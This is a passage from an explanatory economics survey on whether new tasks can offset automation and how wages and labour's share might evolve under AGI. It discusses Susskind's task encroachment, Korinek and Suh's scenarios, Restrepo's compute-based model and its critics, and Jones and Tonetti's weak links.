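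Job titles are even less reliable for judging whether the creation of new work has slowed. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports two series for the share of work in job titles added during the previous decade. Lin's series falls from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000, while one from earlier work by Autor and coauthors rises from 3.8% to 11.4%. Part of the rise may come from record-keeping, because the Census Bureau barely updated its list of titles in 1990. Job titles therefore cannot confirm the 2019 finding that reinstatement has weakened.

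In newer data, Autor and colleagues find that people in new work earn about 1.8% more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium is about 4.7% for job titles introduced since 2000, but it is absent for titles from the 1970s. They argue that new work pays more because few people yet have the expertise, and that the premium fades as others learn it. If so, workers need new tasks to keep appearing in order to maintain the premium.

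New work has also shifted toward higher-paid jobs. In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, near the middle of the earnings distribution. Now more than four in ten have professional or managerial jobs. New tasks may therefore have supported total demand for labor while doing little for the people who lost their old tasks.

### People and horses

Machines could do few of the new tasks that emerged in past decades. The economist Daniel Susskind argues that those decades are therefore a poor guide to a time when machines can do many more. He calls machines' gradual takeover of more kinds of work "task encroachment".

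Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, aimed the argument at Autor, Levy and Murnane, and at a 2015 article in which Autor argued that automation generally raises the value of the tasks it leaves to people. In Susskind's model, each good requires one task that only traditional machines can do and one contested task, which either a person or an "advanced" machine can do. Workers' total income is then:

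labor income = ψ × (1 − i) × output

Here ψ (psi) is the share of spending that goes to contested tasks, and i is the fraction of those tasks that advanced machines do. If ψ is 0.6, labor's share of income is 45% when advanced machines do a quarter of the contested tasks and 30% when they do half. Better traditional machines leave this share unchanged, but better advanced machines raise i and so lower it. As advanced machines accumulate, they displace people from the contested tasks and wages fall toward zero.

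The range of goods in this model never grows, so the model cannot include new tasks. Susskind addresses them in *Technological Unemployment* (2021), this time naming Acemoglu and Restrepo. He points out that richer consumers will want new goods, but machines may be the cheaper way to make those too. His example is that AT&T, the most valuable US company in 1964, had about 759,000 employees, while Apple had 132,000 in 2018. This is weak evidence, because total US employment grew enormously over the same period.

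Susskind's argument about horses is stronger. The economist Wassily Leontief had warned that computers would do to workers what tractors did to horses. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, technology can impoverish workers in this way, but the economy avoids that outcome on the balanced growth path because cheap labor encourages people to invent new tasks for workers. Susskind asks why cheap horses did not encourage people to invent new tasks for horses. He answers that machines had overtaken horses at everything horses could usefully do on a large scale, so a lower price made no difference. The same could happen to people as machines improve.

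In 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed Leontief's comparison of workers to horses by writing that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities, and that horses did not. But comparative advantage alone is not enough to keep people in work. Even a horse is relatively better at some tasks than at others, but horses had no task valuable enough to pay for their feed. Ruling out the same fate for people requires assuming that new tasks will keep appearing in which people are cheaper than machines at a wage they can live on, and that these tasks will arrive about as fast as automation removes old ones.

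Susskind's argument requires machines to take many, but not necessarily all, of the new tasks as well as the old ones, and demand for the remaining human work to grow too slowly to compensate. In support, he cites economists' poor record of predicting what machines cannot do. For example, Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote in 2003 that driving could not readily be automated, and an early kind of driverless car appeared two years later. This record is a good reason to distrust fixed limits on machines, but it concerns tasks that already existed. Susskind is right that the 2018 model assumes, rather than proves, that people will have the advantage in new tasks. But his own pessimistic result depends just as heavily on the assumption that machines will keep gaining on people in the work that remains.

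Susskind's more recent work is less bleak than his 2017 model. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind (2025) argues that some work would be left for people even if machines were more productive at every valuable task. People could still do the tasks in which their disadvantage is smallest. Customers may prefer a person for some things, such as chess, which has become more popular even though computers play it far better. People may also believe that a human ought to make certain moral decisions. But none of this guarantees a living wage. Susskind also calls Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimistic path "very sensitive" to the assumption about new tasks. The summary of his April 2026 lecture, *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026), describes a lasting shortage of work as possible but not inevitable.

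### Whether AI is creating tasks for people

The best measure of new work cannot yet show whether new tasks will keep people in work. Autor and colleagues identify new work from the Census Bureau's list of job titles, which the Bureau last updated in 2018. Their measure therefore misses any titles that have appeared since, including all those from after ChatGPT's release.

Job advertisements are more current but harder to interpret. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites about 1,500 US listings for "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for "AI Workflow Designer" as evidence of reinstatement. These listings show that employers use the titles, but an AI reviewer might simply be an editor who now checks a machine's drafts. The numbers are also very small for an economy the size of the United States. The paper's larger figures, such as 58,000 to 93,000 new roles against 116,000 displaced positions,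 come from applying historical reinstatement ratios of 50% to 80%, so they assume that AI will create work as earlier technologies did.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, compared AI use with workers' reports of the tasks that technology had added to their jobs or taken away, and found no detectable average effect on either. Groups that used AI more also reported more change, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for occupation and country. The estimates are imprecise and cover an early stage of adoption, when firms may be fitting AI into existing jobs.

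US job data are similar. Esposito and Zhang found that, through the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models did not create or destroy jobs at noticeably different rates from other industries. Business formation shows earlier signs of change. Studies they cite found that it rose 10% to 20% in industries where AI can help people start a company. But a new company can employ people in only familiar tasks, or employ nobody except its founder.

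New work may also take longer to appear than job losses. Esposito and Zhang compared industries during the spread of computers, using patents to measure each industry's exposure to automation. By 1982, established firms in more exposed industries had lost jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, relative to less exposed industries, while newer firms had added less than 1%. By 1998 the estimates were a loss of about 9% and a gain of about 6%, but both were too imprecise to show that new firms had made up much of the loss. In Esposito and Zhang's model, gradual adoption of AI reduces paid hours by about a quarter of a percent before they recover, a drop that would be hard to see in the data so far. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had had no effect on payrolls.

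## What the model says when machines can do all work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, could take over new tasks as well as old ones. The standard task model excludes an economy with AGI, so economists have had to change the model to study one.

### Why the standard version stops short of AGI

In the Handbook chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues reserve some tasks for each group of workers, which "rules out the possibility that capital will perform all tasks" and so keeps output finite. Firms in their model build machines out of the economy's own output, at a constant cost. If machines could do everything, and a dollar's worth of machines produced more than a dollar's worth of output, firms could turn that output into more machines and repeat the process without limit. Reserving tasks for workers prevents this, but it also guarantees that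 every group of workers remains needed, so the model cannot be used to determine whether AGI would make any group redundant.

The chapter's wage formulas are also first-order approximations. They measure the effect of a small change and extend it in a straight line. Acemoglu and colleagues leave large changes to future work. With AGI, this method could get the direction of wage changes wrong. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give an example in which capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. An economist who extrapolated from the effect of automation at 70% would predict that wages keep rising over that range.

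### Whether human work has an upper limit

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing resources a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. If the brain's finite computing power limits how complex human work can be, machines will eventually be able to do all of it. Otherwise, some tasks will always be too complex for them.

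Korinek and Suh define tasks much more narrowly than O*NET does. Teaching economics, for example, includes the tasks of recalling a theory and reading students' expressions. They argue that at this level new jobs only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering consists of defining a goal, writing text and judging the result, all of which people did before. New tasks therefore don't protect workers from automation in this model, which supports Susskind's doubts about the 2018 version.

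Wages also depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation spreads the available machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. Labor stays scarcer than capital, and earns more, only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

In the model, a unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital only if capital is plentiful enough relative to labor. When machines can do 80% of tasks, there must be more than four times as much capital as labor. At 90% there must be more than nine times as much, at 99% more than 99 times, and at 100% no amount is enough. Without enough capital, a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns, so wages can collapse even while people still have tasks that no machine can do.

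Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

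Output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18% a year in the second. Korinek and Suh took the dates of 5 and 20 years from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the dates are not forecasts. Comparing the first and last scenarios is more informative. In both, people always have some work that machines cannot do, but in the last, automation temporarily outruns the supply of capital.

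Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model push wages in opposite directions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital eventually stops accumulating and wages fall even under business as usual. When the fixed resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. If machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects, so their model doesn't show which is stronger.

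A government could also protect wages by slowing automation, or society could reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. In the simulation, slower automation keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, focuses on where the economy ends up under two assumptions. The first is that the economy develops AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Using AI for all of it may still be wasteful, since replacing a good therapist, for example, might take an enormous amount of compute. The second assumption is that compute grows without limit. Restrepo discloses that he has been on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.

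Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, if output is to grow without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its value rising forever. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

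Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people maintain the power grid while compute keeps doubling, maintenance becomes scarcer relative to everything else. Its value rises until it exceeds the value of the compute needed to do it, and using machines becomes worthwhile. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. People and AI could each specialize and trade, but when one trading partner is far larger, the smaller one cannot supply enough of its specialty, so the larger one produces that too and its costs set the price.

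If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before AGI, more machines make workers more valuable, because production needs both. After AGI, extra compute adds to output without making workers more productive. Suppose each unit of compute produces one unit of output, the economy has 100 units of compute, and replacing all workers would take another 50. Output is then 150, and workers receive 50, or a third. If the economy's compute doubles to 200, output rises to 250, but workers still receive 50, or a fifth. As compute keeps growing, labor's share of income approaches zero even though wages do not fall.

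Each worker earns the value of the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-intensive task they can do. If it costs $40 an hour to rent enough compute to replace a nurse, the nurse earns $40. Employers would not pay more, and competition between them keeps the wage from falling below what the nurse saves them. If machines never take over some supplementary work, the people who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate it. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect the paper to an older argument that a superintelligence would still find people useful because its own time has other uses.

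Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports this as a prediction about most human work. But Restrepo does not estimate how much work is supplementary, and if none is, machines eventually do some of every kind of work.

The limit on wages also depends on technology staying fixed, as it does in the basic version of the model. In an extension, compute does scientific work too, and better technology multiplies both output and wages. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β (beta), which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology and wages each grow by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. Workers become much richer even as their share of income shrinks toward zero.

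In Restrepo's extension, output grows explosively only if compute does. In Korinek and Suh's version with automated research, growth does become explosive, because higher output funds more capital, which speeds up research. Restrepo leaves out this feedback by taking the growth of compute as given.

### Gradual and sudden wage losses

The path to AGI depends on whether compute or algorithms hold automation back. Suppose compute is the limit, and AI can already translate but needs $100 of compute an hour to do the work of a translator who earns $60. Firms keep the translator until the cost of compute drops to $60. The wage then falls with the price of compute while translators gradually move to work that needs more compute to automate. Once they have all moved, their pay rises again until machines become competitive there too. Total wages in the economy rise throughout this compute-limited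 path.

Now suppose the compute needed to translate would cost only $15 an hour, but nobody yet knows how to make AI do it. The translator's $60 includes a large scarcity premium. Once someone finds the right algorithm, firms switch to AI immediately. If translators can do other work, their pay may rise or fall. If translation was the last of their tasks that machines could not do, their pay drops at once to the cost of replacing them, and total wages may also drop for a time. Restrepo expects the actual path to mix the two patterns.

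### How soon labor's share could shrink

In Restrepo's long-run economy, labor's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where H is human compute and Q is computer capacity. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, which gives 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 for 8 billion people. He puts the capacity of all computers at 10^21, so human compute is 8,000 to 8 million times larger and the limit is still above 99.9%.

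Compute would have to double 13 times to match people on the low estimate and 23 times on the high one. Labor's share could then be at most 50%. The next three doublings would lower that limit to 33%, then 20%, then 11%. Restrepo's figures imply that compute doubled about every 1.6 years between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, it would match people between about 2044 and 2060.

The figure of 10^21 comes from a 2023 source, and every tenfold increase since then brings the crossing point 3.3 doublings closer. If computers now have 100 times that capacity, about 6 to 16 doublings remain. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10^18 as the combined capacity of all human brains, which would mean that computers passed it long ago.

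The number for human compute is probably the weaker input. Wages depend on how much compute an AI system needs to do a person's work, which may differ greatly from what the brain uses. If AI needs only a thousandth as much, the crossing point comes ten doublings sooner. The formula also applies only after machines have taken on all bottleneck work, so economists cannot use it to predict labor's share before then.

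### Whether workers as a group gain

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot lower total wages, though some workers may lose. Suppose a representative 1% of workers leave for a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before. If production has constant returns to scale, meaning that halving all inputs halves output, they make 1% of the old economy's output. The rest of the economy loses what they contributed, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If they produced more than that in the zone, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

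In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Workers today already benefit from machines, so total wages could fall from their present level without contradicting Restrepo's result. In Korinek and Suh's example of a sudden collapse, the wage when machines can do everything is the same as when they can do nothing, but about 85% below its peak. Restrepo's analysis also allows total wages to fall when algorithms hold automation back. He has therefore shown that workers would be better off than in a world without compute, but not that they would be better off than they are now.

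The argument also depends on constant returns. A zone with 1% of the workforce might not be able to support the old economy's full range of specialists and factories. Thompson and colleagues add that constant returns may fail on the consumer's side, because people want different things as they get richer. Richer people may spend a larger share of their income on health care and entertainment, or compete for goods that only a few can have.

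The zone would also have to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy and minerals. Restrepo concedes that his argument would then fail, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from labor, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labor. This is a good answer for people in general but not for those who own only their labor. If wages fell from 70 to 40 while income from land rose from 30 to 80, total income would rise from 100 to 120, but people without land would lose 43% of their income.

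Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then not receive the value of what they produce, contrary to Restrepo's assumption. The idea of a separate zone would also be weaker, because workers could retreat to one only if they had the right to leave and access to land and equipment.

Their last objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, but if chips and algorithms both stop improving, more compute will cost proportionally more money. Firms might then stop building it before replacing people becomes worthwhile. Slower growth in compute would only delay Restrepo's outcome, but if growth stopped,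 labor's share could settle well above zero.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace athletes, because people watch sports partly to see human effort. They accept that the economy could still grow without automating every task. The objection matters more for wages, because pay for human performance could keep rising with output if people valued it ever more highly as they got richer and accepted no substitute. In that case, Restrepo's limit would not apply.

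### The last tasks to automate

How quickly an economy could approach AGI depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these "weak links", because a shortage of one holds back the rest. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a tenth of the workforce in each. If machines did nine of them in unlimited amounts, output would rise tenfold. If all the displaced workers then moved to the tenth task, output would reach 100 times its original level. Better machines would then add nothing more until they could also do the tenth task.

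Jones and Tonetti find that weak links mattered in the past too. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. However, they dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

In their simulations of the future, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains will come late because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

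These dates are much less certain than the mechanism. The simulations come from a preliminary version dated March 29, 2026, and the numbers have changed noticeably. Less than three weeks earlier, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited the paper for output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. By July, the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

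Weak links, the last few tasks that machines cannot do, could greatly benefit the workers who can do them. These workers would receive nearly all the gains from better machines elsewhere, unless too many others could move into the same tasks. They would also have the most to lose from a sudden advance in algorithms.
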